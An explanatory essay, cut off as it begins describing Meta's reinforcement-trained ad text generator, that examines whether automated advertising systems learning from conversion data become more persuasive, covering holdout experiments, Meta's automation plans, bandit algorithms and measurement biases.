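# Advertising systems that generate and refine content on real conversions: do they learn to persuade, and is that a risk?

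## The advertising loop and the claim made about it

Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Google, Amazon and TikTok all sell advertising space, and in the last few years they have begun to make the ads too. An advertiser provides a product picture and a budget. Software then writes the text, makes the image, chooses who sees the ad, counts how many of them buy, and uses that count when it makes the next ad. Some researchers and campaigners worry that this software, run for long enough on enough people, will become very persuasive, perhaps more so than anything academics have measured in experiments. Whether they are right depends on what happens at each step, which is easiest to see by following a single ad.

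### One ad, followed through the loop

Suppose two people run a shop that sells a wool blanket. One of them uploads a photograph, sets a budget and selects purchases as the objective from the platform's menu. A generator, an AI model that writes or draws ads, then produces the content of the ad, which advertisers call the "creative", in four competing versions, called "variants". One variant describes the loom and the weaver, another offers free returns, a third promises a lower heating bill, and the last says that only forty blankets remain.

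The platform then decides who sees the ads. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) explains that Facebook auctions each free ad slot. Facebook combines the advertiser's bid with its own estimate of the probability that this particular person will take the action the advertiser wants, and with a quality score that depends partly on how often people hide the ad. The blanket shop can therefore win against a higher bidder when the platform rates the person as a likely blanket buyer. Each showing of an ad to one person is called an impression.

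Suppose each variant reaches 5,000 people once, for a total of 20,000 impressions. The "only forty" ad gets 75 clicks, a click-through rate (CTR, or clicks divided by impressions) of 1.5%. The loom ad gets 50, or 1%. The shop's goal is conversions rather than clicks. A conversion is whatever action the advertiser wants, which here is a purchase but could elsewhere be a sign-up or a donation. The platform tracks purchases through a pixel, a small piece of code that the shop adds to its order confirmation page and that notifies the platform whenever the page loads. Facebook accepts the advertiser's description of what kind of event the pixel marks. Eight people buy, four of them after seeing the "only forty" ad. The conversion rate, counted here per person shown an ad, is 8 in 20,000, or 0.04%.

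In the simplest case, the software uses these results to show the "only forty" ad more often and retire the rest. It can also change what the generator writes, so that the next batch consists of four ads about dwindling stock. If nobody at the shop or the platform chooses among them, the loop is closed, meaning that measured responses to old ads change the new ones with little or no human choice in between. The delivery system, which decides who sees each ad, uses the same purchases to update its predictions about who buys blankets. After a few more rounds, the conversion rate is 24 in 20,000, three times the initial rate.

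### What a rising conversion rate can mean

The shop is pleased. What has happened to its customers is much less clear.

Perhaps the ads changed people's decisions, and some who would have kept their money bought because the talk of dwindling stock made them hurry. Perhaps the delivery system got better at finding people who were already shopping for a blanket and would have found this one anyway. Or perhaps people who already wanted a wool blanket learned from the ad that this shop sold one, in which case the ad caused the sale without persuading anyone to want a blanket. Informing and persuading can also overlap. If "only forty left" is true, it is useful news to someone who has decided to buy a blanket, but it also puts pressure on anyone still undecided.

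Advertisers can settle part of this with a holdout experiment, in which the platform randomly chooses a group of people who never see the ad. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain, 2018) defines incrementality as the share of a change that the campaign caused. The incremental effect is the conversion rate with the ad minus the rate without it. On Facebook, as Gordon and colleagues explain, the ad still enters auctions for people in the holdout, but when it wins, Facebook shows them the runner-up. The experiment therefore compares the ad with whatever would have filled the space if the shop had not advertised.

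Here are two invented histories of the blanket campaign, each with a holdout the same size as the group that saw the ads. The shop's ordinary sales report would look the same in both.

| | Purchases among 20,000 people shown the ads | Purchases among 20,000 people held out | Purchases the ads caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Last round, if only the audience changed | 24 | 20 | 4 |
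| Last round, if the ads became more effective | 24 | 4 | 20 |

In the middle row, the recorded conversion rate has tripled, but the ads add only as many conversions as they did at the start. Researchers often express this incremental effect as lift, the extra conversions as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway. Lift in that row has fallen from 100% to 20% because the software now spends more of the budget on people who would have converted without the ads.

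The bottom row is still ambiguous. A holdout separates sales the ads caused from sales that merely followed them, but it doesn't show whether the ads persuaded the buyers or informed them. Determining that requires looking at what the ads contained and who responded to them.

Real counts as small as these would also be mostly noise. The median experiment that Gordon and colleagues studied covered about 7.3 million users, far more than a shop with 20,000 could include. Even advertisers who could run a holdout more commonly run an ordinary campaign without one, since a holdout means not showing the ad to part of the audience. Most advertisers therefore watch the recorded rate, which can't distinguish the last two rows of the table.

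### The worry as five claims

The fear about self-improving ads runs several claims together. Spelled out, they are:

1. The system gets behavioral feedback on a vast scale.
2. It learns from that feedback.
3. What it learns is persuasion.
4. The result exceeds what academic studies of persuasion have found.
5. The skill carries over to matters more serious than shopping.

Each needs its own evidence. On scale, Meta (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September 2026, and that it delivered 10% more ad impressions in that quarter than a year earlier. Single campaigns can also be large. The median campaign in the experiments of Gordon and colleagues collected over 22 million impressions. But less of this data is informative than the totals suggest, because most impressions lead to no conversion and a person who scrolls past gives no reason. The blanket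 shop got eight purchases from its first 20,000 impressions, which is too few for a generator to learn what motivates people. Billions of impressions help only if the platform pools results across advertisers, so that what sold blankets also shapes the ads for lamps.

The advertising loop learns when later ads do better because of earlier results, rather than because of a change of season or a price cut. If only the delivery system learns, and not the generator, the loop gets better at choosing who sees the ads, but the ads themselves become no more persuasive.

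The table and the recorded conversion rate don't show whether the learning amounts to persuasion. Comparing the results with academic work requires a common scale. Experimenters typically show people a message and then ask what they think, while an ad platform records whether they bought something, and it isn't obvious how to convert between purchases and points on an opinion questionnaire.

An advertising system that has found that scarcity sells blankets may have learned what persuades people in general, or only what sells blankets. Its sales record would look the same either way, so telling the two apart requires trying the method outside shopping, such as on voting or vaccination.

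Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For example, platforms might learn from billions of responses without learning to persuade. Even if the loop turns out to be no more persuasive than the messages in academic studies, a lesser worry remains, because persuasion of ordinary strength might still matter a good deal when it costs almost nothing to make and reaches billions of people.

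### A clear statement of the worry

In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, Kopp (2026) makes the case about as plainly as anyone. Her June 2026 report for the Center for Digital Democracy, a Washington advocacy group, covers advertising to children and teenagers, especially in California. She divides the business into six layers, from data collection to measurement, and lists ten trends that cut across them. She thinks advertisers on Meta may soon need to supply only a goal, a budget and one product image.

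In Trend 4, the relevant one here, she argues that closed feedback loops keep refining which tactics and emotional appeals work on which users. The platforms leave targeting, creative and optimization to AI that learns from billions of interactions, producing "a system that gets better at moving people over time". Nobody outside the companies oversees the persuasive strategies it finds. Of the five claims, she confidently affirms those about scale, learning and persuasion. Her report is about selling, and it largely leaves open whether the same skill would sway a vote.

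Kopp takes a more formal description of the loop from the researcher Louis Rosenberg, who uses control theory, the branch of engineering behind the thermostat. The commercial objective is the temperature setting, people's behavior is the temperature of the room, measurement is the thermometer, and the optimizer switches the heating. This comparison explains why one might expect the system to get closer to its objective with every cycle. But an ad platform can also raise the reading without changing anyone's behavior, by shifting delivery toward likelier buyers, which is like moving the thermometer to a warmer room.

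Kopp's account tends to merge the likelihood that an ad will persuade someone with the likelihood that the person will convert. Under Trend 3, she writes that when Meta's or Google's software selects which users see which ads, it is modeling who is most likely to be persuaded, whatever the platform calls this. The auction that Gordon and colleagues described in 2022 instead uses the probability that a person will convert after seeing the ad. Someone who already has the advertised blanket in her basket scores very high on that measure, though she no longer needs persuading. The gap between the two quantities may be narrowing. Kopp notes that in April 2025 Meta launched a measurement system that uses AI to estimate which sales an ad caused. A loop that optimized for those estimates would aim much more directly at changing behavior, provided the estimates were reasonably accurate.

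The evidence for Trend 4 is thin. Its one footnote cites Meta's and Google's product documentation and refers back to Kopp's own chapters on targeting and on creative. Product documentation can show that a company designed its product to optimize, but not that people have become easier to persuade. In the chapter on creative, Kopp describes the AI making a variant, observing the response, adjusting, and compounding what it learns over billions of impressions, but she gives no measurement or source for this. She does cite Amazon's internal data, in which campaigns with AI-generated images bring a 10.3% higher return on ad spending, and trade coverage that credits personalized videos from the fashion retailer Shein with a 45% higher click-through rate. She doesn't report a holdout group for either figure. Brands that use Amazon's AI tools also advertise five times as many products as brands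 that don't, so the two groups probably differ in more than their use of AI-generated images.

*AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy's 13 August press release launching the report, describes feedback loops that "get better at influencing children with every cycle". It asks lawmakers to make companies disclose what their systems maximize, to require independent audits, and to outlaw the closed measurement loop where children are concerned. A group that wants a law has reason to state the danger as strongly as it can. But Kopp's complaint about oversight partly explains the missing numbers. The platforms control most of the data on how their own ads perform, and she knows of no law that specifically requires them to reveal how their measurement systems work, so an outside group could not easily have measured what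 she asserts. Kopp also discloses that she used Anthropic's Claude to find sources and draft prose, and says that she read every cited source herself.

The opposite view is that ads have little effect on most people who see them, and that the optimizer is useful mainly because it finds buyers. Supporters of this view can cite Gordon and colleagues' analysis of 663 randomized Facebook experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. For outcomes at the purchase end of the sales funnel, the median lift was 5%, and the median gain was about two extra conversions per 10,000 people exposed.

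## Finding which steps of ad creation are already automated

If the blanket shop's owners write every ad themselves, the software can't show anyone a better ad than the best one they gave it, however much it learns about who buys blankets. So the dispute over whether ad software persuades people or merely finds buyers depends partly on which steps the software does. Meta has said it wants to automate nearly all of them.

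### The plan for full automation

In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg divided advertising into creative, targeting and measurement. Meta began with measurement, so that it could organize the business around results instead of impressions. It then automated targeting, and it now discourages advertisers from restricting their audience because it believes its software finds interested people better than they can. He thought Meta was "pretty close" to automating the creative too. The goal was that a business would eventually only have to state an objective, connect a bank account and read the results, though it could still supply its own creative. He called this "the ultimate business results machine" in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, from the same year.

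Zuckerberg gave no date in the interview, but the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to let brands fully create and target ads with AI by the end of 2026. China Daily's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation using AI, WSJ reports* (2025) quotes the Journal as reporting that Meta's tools could already make variations of existing ads and that the company now wanted to create advertising concepts from scratch. According to Verdict, a brand would upload a product image and set a budget, and the AI would produce the images, video and text. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, so the deadline was never a public promise.

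The idea upset people who make ads for a living. EMARKETER's *Meta launches 11 new AI ad tools at Cannes Lions 2025* reports that Meta's leaders later emphasized partnership over replacement. One of them, Nicola Mendelsohn, said that creative teams once made a few ads a year and that AI now allows tens of thousands of variations a day.

An ad system can be fully automated without being a closed loop, though. It could write every ad from a photograph and a budget and never change how it writes in response to what sells. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer, Ben Thompson, brought up producing more ads, testing them and seeing what works. Zuckerberg agreed, but went on to talk about sparing businesses the work. Finding out whether sales figures affect the writing requires looking at the products.

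### What Meta had released by early December 2026

Campaign setup was automated fairly early. By the third quarter of 2025, the trade news site PPC Land was reporting that setup was automated end to end for campaigns aimed at sales, app installs or leads (contact details from possible customers).

A tool Meta presented in June 2026 comes much closer to the loop. According to PPC Land (2026), it analyzes an advertiser's past campaigns, shows which ads are doing well and why, and helps generate new ones from that analysis. The advertiser tests these, and the results inform the next round. A feature Meta calls "brand memory" picks up the advertiser's tone from its existing ads. In *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes Meta's summary of the tool as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next".

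Two details limit what one can conclude from that phrase. Meta was still testing the tool in June and offered it to selected advertisers first, with a wider release planned for the following months. Meta also described the tool as generating ads from what works for the particular business, which for the blanket shop would mean eight purchases. Hutchinson adds that the tool will include notes on how people respond to ads across each app, so a small shop would get some pooled information, but general trends give far less detail than billions of individual responses.

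Ads Manager, the ordinary control panel for Meta's ads, already included a milder version of the same idea. Its text generator uses past ad performance to suggest different angles for the message. In June, Meta said it would extend the generator from headlines and main text to words inside images.

In October Meta added more tools for advertisers. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's business assistant, a chatbot for advertisers, would remember what a business tried last quarter and be able to generate parts of an ad, update the targeting and change the budget. Meta was also testing a way for brands to upload their guidelines. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio in which marketers make several versions of one video by changing the audio, length, captions or final scene.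 Meta's personal AI assistant, Muse, gained a small-business version that analyzes ad results, optimizes ads and drafts campaigns, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*.

Meta does not appear to have announced by early December that it had met the end-of-2026 target, and its announcements suggest that it hadn't. On 23 November, Expansión's *De Google a los agentes de IA* (2026) still presented the central step as a proposal. In its example, a shop with 10,000 products would let AI make the images, text and videos for each one and choose which version each audience sees. Meta told the magazine that businesses that followed its assistant's recommendations got 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion. As with Amazon's figures on AI-generated images, those businesses may have differed from the others to begin with.

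The answer also depends on how literally one takes the target. A shop that uploads a photograph and accepts every suggestion may already get something close to the ad that the Journal described. Letting a business connect a bank account and do nothing else is a much stronger requirement, and Meta's announcements don't show that this is possible yet.

### What advertisers hand over

Meta's figures on the use of its AI ad tools are large and rather vague. Its marketing chief, Alex Schultz, said in June 2026 that more than 8 million advertisers were using its generative creative tools, but an advertiser who accepts one rewritten headline might count the same as one who lets Meta make everything. Marketing Dive reported after the third quarter of 2025 that Meta's end-to-end AI ad products were bringing in revenue at a rate of over $60 billion a year. Those products include Advantage+, a suite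 that handles targeting and budgets as well as creative, so the total doesn't show how much is spent on machine-written ads.

Interviews with agencies show more clearly which steps people delegate. In April 2026, Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* found mixed reviews of Meta's tools. Jeremy Schulkin of the agency Hawke Media said that Advantage+ campaigns made up 60% to 70% of the agency's spending on Meta, mostly to place ads and optimize budgets, though he complained that the software drifted toward low-quality placements. Daniel Johnson of We Scale Startups had also seen gains from automation outside creative work, but in his tests Meta's creative tools consistently did worse than the third-party systems he uses to generate ads. Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch had found no brand willing to let Meta's tools take over its creative work.

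Brand control is one reason for the reluctance, and legal risk is another. Aaron Edwards, who runs The Charles Group, said most of his clients worry about the legal risks of using AI-generated images without disclosing them. His agency still uses AI agents outside Meta to rework ad text. An advertiser can therefore refuse Meta's generator and still run AI-written copy, so Meta's user count is a poor measure of how much advertising AI writes.

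Automating the audience step increases demand for writing. Andromeda, the part of Meta's delivery system that shortlists ads for each person, works best with a wide range of material. One of Edwards's clients asked for 300 different ads under a single concept. After his team planned for four types of customer and five new concepts for each, the job grew to 1,000 ads. He thinks several distinct ideas do better than many small variations, but a small team will struggle to write enough by hand with either approach.

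Some advertisers automate more than they intended. Owen said her team keeps finding new AI features that Meta has switched on without telling them. She has also felt pressure to accept minor changes, such as overlays and contrast adjustments, because she fears her ads will perform worse if she refuses. Meta spokesperson Alisha Swinteck replied that the company doesn't penalize advertisers who opt out, and that since March 2026 an advertiser's choice to opt out of the creative features has carried over to future campaigns.

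A company won't use a saved opt-out if it doesn't know it has been enrolled. In June the outdoor retailer REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI personalization tool, which altered a supplier's photograph and left a deformed bicycle in a live Instagram ad. PPC Land (2026) reports that the image circulated for about a week. Nobody at REI had approved the altered picture. The episode shows that a tool's settings can remove human approval without the advertiser intending it, but it doesn't show that the tool was learning from sales.

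These agency executives sell the kind of work that Meta proposes to do itself, and some of their clients are big brands with a lot to protect. The interviews probably understate how much small advertisers delegate, because a shop with no designer has less reason to refuse automation.

### Checking each step

A reader can sort any of these products by asking who decides each step between the brief and the next ad, what information the decision uses, and what a good or bad result changes. The result might change only which existing ads the platform shows, and to whom. It might change the generator's input, for example by adding a summary of last month's best ads to its instructions. Or it might change the generator itself, if the company trains the model further on ad results.

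When a company's description is unclear, it helps to ask whether the generator would have written a different next batch if the loom ad, rather than the "only forty" ad, had sold the most blankets. If the batch would have been the same, only the delivery system is learning.

Finally, separate what a company has announced from what advertisers can use, and that from what many of them do use. For Meta in early December 2026, the answers look roughly like this:

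| Step | Who decides | Signal | What the result changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Advertiser | Sales goal, product data, brand guidelines | The advertiser's next request | Available; upload of guidelines in testing in October |
| Writing | Advertiser or generator | Product images and data, sometimes past results | The generator's input, where it uses past results | Widely used in some form; extent unclear |
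| Approval | Advertiser, or nobody if a default setting lets changes through | The advertiser's judgment | Which drafts run | Available; shared approval tool in testing in June |
| Audience | Delivery system, within any limits the advertiser sets | Predicted response | Choice among existing ads | Widely used |
| Budget | Advertiser sets the total, software can divide it | Progress toward the objective | Choice among existing ads | Widely used; changes through the assistant announced in October |
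| Measurement | Meta's software | Recorded clicks and conversions | The delivery system's predictions | Widely used |
| Next version | Advertiser, with help from the generator | Results of earlier ads | The generator's input | In testing with selected advertisers in June, wider release planned |

The clearest evidence of learning is in the audience row. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* explains that Andromeda cuts tens of millions of possible ads to a shortlist, and a larger model picks the winner. Meta's models used to tie results to the label of a particular ad or campaign, and lost much of their value when the label changed. Now a language model describes each ad by shared attributes such as brand, color and style, so results for one wool blanket can inform predictions about another that nobody has seen yet.

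The worry about self-improving ads depends on this kind of pooling across advertisers, but here the pooling happens in the part of the system that chooses ads. A prediction about who will respond carries over from one blanket to the next, and a generator would need some further connection to turn that prediction into better writing. Meta credits improvements to its ranking system with 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Better matching of ads to people could produce gains like those even if the ads stayed the same.

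The boundary between choosing and writing is also becoming less clear. In June, Meta said its sales campaigns would soon use a product's title, price, description and availability to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time. TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* reports that Meta expects advertisers to spend less time making content and more time supplying this kind of context. The number of possible ads is large but fixed if the software only rearranges parts the shop provided. The software belongs in the last row of the table if it also rewrites those parts based on what sold.

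In that row, a person still reviews the ads, though perhaps not carefully. A shop owner might read four new ads that say stock is running low and reject them because the storeroom is full, which interrupts the loop. But if an owner using the same product approves every batch in a few seconds, the loop is almost fully automated.

Advertisers can also use ad results to make new ads without Meta's generator. In April 2026 Meta opened its ad system to outside AI models, including Claude and ChatGPT. Meta (2026) tells developers that an advertiser can limit what such an agent may do, for instance by letting it read performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or creative. An advertiser who lets an agent both read the data and change the creative could have it check results and replace ads overnight. It isn't clear how many advertisers do this.

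The same questions apply to Google, Amazon and TikTok. The Keyword reports that a 2026 update to Google's Demand Gen campaigns uses Veo, Google's video model, to make video ads from still images, and describes Google and Meta as converging on the same features. Amazon offers AI-generated images, and Kopp cited their reported returns. Both companies' tools belong in the writing row. They also belong in the last row only if the sales from one video or image affect how the software makes the next.

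## Choosing among ad variants while they run

Ad software can respond to results by changing how often it shows each existing ad, without writing new ones. Platforms have offered this for years. It is the easiest part of the loop to analyze because statisticians have studied the underlying problem since the 1930s.

### Sixty ads from twelve parts

In dynamic creative optimization, the advertiser supplies parts of an ad and the platform combines them automatically. Five headlines, four images and three buttons make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 variants. Meta's *Ad Creatives*, a developer guide from April 2026, allows up to ten images and five each of titles, body texts, descriptions and buttons, enough for 6,250 combinations. MarTech's *Facebook’s dynamic creative can generate up to 6,250 versions of an ad* gave the same number when the feature was new. Facebook's *dynamic creative* (2017) presented the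 feature as a way to avoid building all these versions by hand.

Meta's software then tests the combinations and shifts delivery toward the best performers. According to Meta's *Dynamic Creative*, it picks a combination for each impression and learns how the parts perform across audiences. Advertisers who want sales must set it to optimize for conversions. The guides don't specify the rule for choosing combinations, but the standard textbook rules show what any such system can learn and how fast.

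### Split tests and bandits

The blanket shop could run a split test, giving the loom ad and the "only forty" ad half the impressions each for two weeks and then dropping the loser. This would measure both ads equally well, but half the impressions would go to the worse ad until the test ended.

A bandit algorithm moves impressions toward the better variants while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one she knows less about.

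Always choosing the best performer so far is risky. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated this rule with three options that succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. In some runs, a weaker option happened to succeed early, and the rule kept choosing it without testing the others enough. Picking an option at random some of the time, a method called epsilon-greedy, avoids this problem but keeps trying options that have already clearly done worse.

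Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, chooses each ad with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The simplest version uses a Beta-Bernoulli model:

1. Treat every impression as a weighted coin toss that ends in a click or no click. Each ad has its own click probability, which is unknown but constant.
2. Describe the current knowledge of that probability with a beta distribution, a curve over all values from 0 to 1. It starts as Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so every click rate is equally plausible.
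3. After each impression, add 1 to the first number if the person clicked and 1 to the second if not. The curve narrows as results accumulate.
4. To choose the next ad, draw one random value from each ad's curve and show the ad with the highest draw.

Here are two invented rounds for the blanket shop, with 2,000 impressions in each.

| | "Only forty" ad | Loom ad |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in round one | 15 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
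| Updated belief | Beta(16, 986) | Beta(11, 991) |
| Chance of being the better ad, and share of round two | 84% | 16% |
| Clicks in round two | 25 of 1,680 | 3 of 320 |
| Updated belief | Beta(41, 2641) | Beta(14, 1308) |
| Chance of being the better ad, and share of round three | 90% | 10% |

The loom ad keeps a small share because it might still be the better one. How often an ad is shown depends on both its average click rate and how uncertain that rate is. Russo and colleagues compare three options, with 600 successes in 1,000 trials, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. The last two have the same success rate, but Thompson sampling would choose the barely tested third option 18% of the time and the second almost never.

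Statisticians judge these rules by their regret, which is the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. Over T impressions, regret is the sum of θ* − θₜ, where θ* is the best ad's true click rate and θₜ is the true rate of the ad shown at impression t. If the blanket ads' true rates are 1.5% and 1%, each showing of the loom ad loses 0.005 expected clicks. Regret is therefore 5 clicks in round one and 1.6 in round two, where a split test would have lost another 5.

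*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that with K variants and T impressions, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most a constant times √(KT ln T). The average loss per impression therefore shrinks toward zero in a long campaign. But going from 4 variants to 60 almost quadruples the bound.

Bandits also collect less data on the ads that do worse. After round two, the shop has shown the "only forty" ad 2,680 times and the loom ad 1,320 times, and the gap will keep growing. That is good for sales, but it leaves less evidence than a split test would about how much worse the loom ad was, or why.

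### Different ads for different people

An ordinary bandit looks for a single best ad. A contextual bandit also uses information about the viewer and the situation, so it can learn that the loom ad does better with people who browse craft pages and the "only forty" ad with people comparing prices. Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* describes a product with a similar aim. The product makes several variations of an ad and shows each account the one that account is most likely to respond to.

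*PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest now uses. It scores the versions of each ad using the image and layout, past results, the viewer's demographics and shopping intent, and details such as the time of day. It usually shows the highest-scoring version but occasionally picks another at random, because new versions have no history and users' preferences change.

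In a live test, PinDCO raised CTR across all Pinterest ads by 3.09% compared with a simple rule that ignored the viewer. For ads with several versions, the gain was 9.5%. Those ads also became about 5% taller relative to their width, even though the system penalizes tall ads, so some of the extra clicks may have come from taking up more of the screen. The system also tended to show layouts with several products to people with strong shopping intent and single images to people who were only browsing, which looks more like fitting the format to what people are already doing than changing their minds.

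### A bandit at a bank

The textbook procedure updates its counts after every impression. Large ad servers handle too many requests at once to do this, and results arrive late. Real systems therefore usually set each ad's share of impressions, serve a batch and then recalculate the shares. Thompson sampling suits this approach because each ad's probability of being best can be used as its share of the next batch.

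Schwartz, Bradlow and Fader (2017), in *Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, tested a batched version in the summer of 2012 with a large US bank that wanted people to apply for savings accounts. The bank's agency had made 12 ads (four concepts in three sizes), and the campaign delivered about 757 million impressions over 62 days. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the impressions to Thompson sampling, which updated each ad's share roughly every week, and kept the other 20% on an even rotation. Their model estimated how well each ad did on each website, using data from the other sites when a site had little of its own.

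The bandit's conversion rate was 8% higher than the even rotation's, which meant about 240 extra customers on a base of roughly 3,000 for the same advertising budget. The gain came from matching ads to websites better, not from moving money to websites with likelier customers, because the bank had already bought a set number of impressions in each place.

It is still a gain over showing the same 12 ads evenly, and is weak evidence of how many customers the bank gained because of the campaign as a whole. More than half of the recorded conversions came from retargeting (showing ads to people who had already visited the bank's site), and many of those people might have applied anyway.

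Schwartz and colleagues then used the data to simulate other rules. Several simple ones did at least as well as the method they had used in the field. Testing the ads evenly for a week or two and then keeping each website's winner beat the even rotation by 10%, and always following each website's best performer so far beat it by 14%. In these simulations, treating websites separately mattered more than the choice of bandit rule. Updating daily instead of weekly added 3% at most.

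Showing the best ad on each website from the start would have gained 36%. But the simulations treated the observed conversion rates as the true rates, and 200 of the 532 combinations of website, size and concept had no conversions. Some of the apparent room for improvement is therefore probably due to chance.

### What the evidence costs

How many impressions does it take to tell two ads apart? A common rule of thumb for a split test is

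n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where n is the number of impressions per variant, p is the click or conversion rate, and d is the difference the advertiser wants to detect. The 16 comes from a more general formula, which *Sample size*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains term by term. If the advertiser accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of catching one that is, the multiplier is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 16.

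If two ads have CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3%, p is about 0.032 and d is 0.002, so each ad needs about 124,000 impressions, which a busy campaign can manage. For a similar relative improvement of 6.7% on a conversion rate of 0.1%, d is only 0.000067, and each ad needs about 3.6 million impressions.

The two tests need similar numbers of events per ad, about 4,000 clicks or 3,600 purchases. Purchases are much rarer than clicks, so collecting enough of them takes 29 times as many impressions. Comparing 60 variants takes about 7 million impressions for clicks and 216 million for purchases. The median campaign in the Facebook experiments of Gordon and colleagues had a little over 22 million impressions, enough to compare six variants on purchases at this precision.

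A small shop is much further from having enough data. The "only forty" ad sold four blankets from its 5,000 impressions. If the loom ad sold two from the same number, Thompson sampling would split the next batch 77 to 23 in favor of the "only forty" ad. With one more loom sale, the split would be 64 to 36. Even a doubling of the conversion rate, from 0.04% to 0.08%, takes about 60,000 impressions per ad to detect reliably. A bandit can act on weaker evidence than a split test requires, and it loses fewer sales in the meantime, but it still needs data to tell two similar ads apart.

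A platform as a whole has far more data, but it is spread over far more ads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform serves 10 billion impressions a day across 10 million ads. Each ad would average 1,000 impressions a day and need almost ten years to reach 3.6 million impressions. Real traffic is very uneven, so the biggest advertisers can learn a lot about their own ads while most others learn little.

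Sharing evidence between variants helps because the 60 blanket ads contain only 12 parts. In an even test, each headline appears in a fifth of the impressions. *Efficient Optimal Selection for Composited Advertising Creatives with Tree Structure* (2021) describes a standard method that predicts an ad's success by adding up contributions from its parts. This saves a lot of data as long as a good headline is good with every image. If "only forty left" works beside a picture of an almost empty shelf but looks silly beside a full one, the software has to learn how the headline performs with each image, and the method saves less data. *Automated Creative Optimization for E-Commerce Advertising* (2021) describes the resulting problem as a huge number of possible ads with extremely sparse feedback.

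Another approach is to fill gaps in the data with predictions. *Two-stage dynamic creative optimization under sparse ambiguous samples for e-commerce advertising* (2023) uses a ranking model to score ads that too few people have seen, then uses a bandit algorithm to choose among five images. The predictions make the search manageable, but an ad that the model wrongly scores low may never be shown enough to correct the mistake.

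The easiest solution is to optimize for clicks, which lets the system learn much faster. But in the bank data, click-through rates and conversion rates had essentially no correlation across the 532 combinations. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that a bandit optimizing for clicks would have won up to 12% fewer customers than the same bandit optimizing for conversions. A system that optimizes for clicks may mostly learn how to make people curious enough to click.

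### How the results mislead

A common mistake is to stop too early. Suppose two ads are equally good, and the shop checks for a winner after each of ten equal batches, using the usual 5% threshold every time. The shop has about a 19% chance of finding a false winner at some point.

Early results are especially unreliable when conversions are rare. On one website in the bank experiment, the first week produced a single conversion, for the second ad concept in one size. A rule based only on observed conversion rates would have given that ad all of the following week's impressions in that size. Thompson sampling gave it 33%. By the sixth period, the third concept had the largest share, 41%, but it had only two conversions and the second had one, from about 400,000 impressions each, which was too small a difference to show which ad was better.

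Delayed purchases cause a different error. If someone sees a blanket ad on Monday and buys the following weekend, the software counts the impression as a failure for several days. That does little harm if the delay is the same for every ad. But the "only forty" ad is likely to produce quick purchases, while someone drawn in by the loom and the weaver may think it over for a week. A bandit that updates daily would then favor urgency even if both ads eventually sold the same number of blankets. This bias is important for anyone worried about manipulation because no one has to intend it. Waiting longer before counting failures reduces the bias but slows learning.

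People also stop responding to an ad they have seen many times, which advertisers call creative fatigue. Digital Ad Expert's *Dynamic Creative*, from a training site, describes the symptoms as a falling click-through rate and a rising cost per conversion as people see the ad more often. It gives no measurements, so it is better evidence of what advertisers look out for than of how large the effect is.

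Ads can wear out, drawing fewer clicks as people see them repeatedly. This breaks the assumption that each ad has a constant click rate, and a bandit speeds up wear-out by showing the winner most. If the "only forty" ad gets 75 clicks from its first 5,000 impressions and 40 from the next 5,000, its current rate is 0.8%, below the loom ad's 1%, but its overall average is still 1.15%. A bandit that weighs all results equally will therefore keep showing it more often. Software can give old results less weight, but that means discarding data that were already scarce. Schwartz and colleagues didn't track repeated exposure in the bank campaign, though they thought it unlikely to have changed which ads won.

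Finally, the audience can change during a campaign. The bank's retargeted impressions converted about eight times as often as those on portals such as Yahoo. An ad shown mostly during a week of heavy retargeting would look much better than it was. Schwartz and colleagues avoided this by comparing ads within each website. On a platform that picks the audience for each ad, even variants running at the same time can reach different kinds of people, a problem known as divergent delivery.

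### A fixed set of choices

Even a bandit free of all these errors can only choose among the ads it has. It can't write a fifth ad for the blanket shop, or detect that customers mainly want to know whether the blanket is machine washable. Adding more variants improves the best result it can reach, but with diminishing returns. When Pinterest's engineers let their system consider more versions of each ad, the gain in clicks rose quickly at first and then leveled off.

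At Pinterest, writing ads and choosing among them are still largely separate. As future work, Hao and colleagues suggest using the preferences their system learns from live traffic to guide the ad generator more directly.

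## Training a text generator on ad results

By early 2024, Meta was testing a text generator that had learned from live ad results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text and was rewarded in training for writing ads that people click. All five authors work or used to work at Meta.

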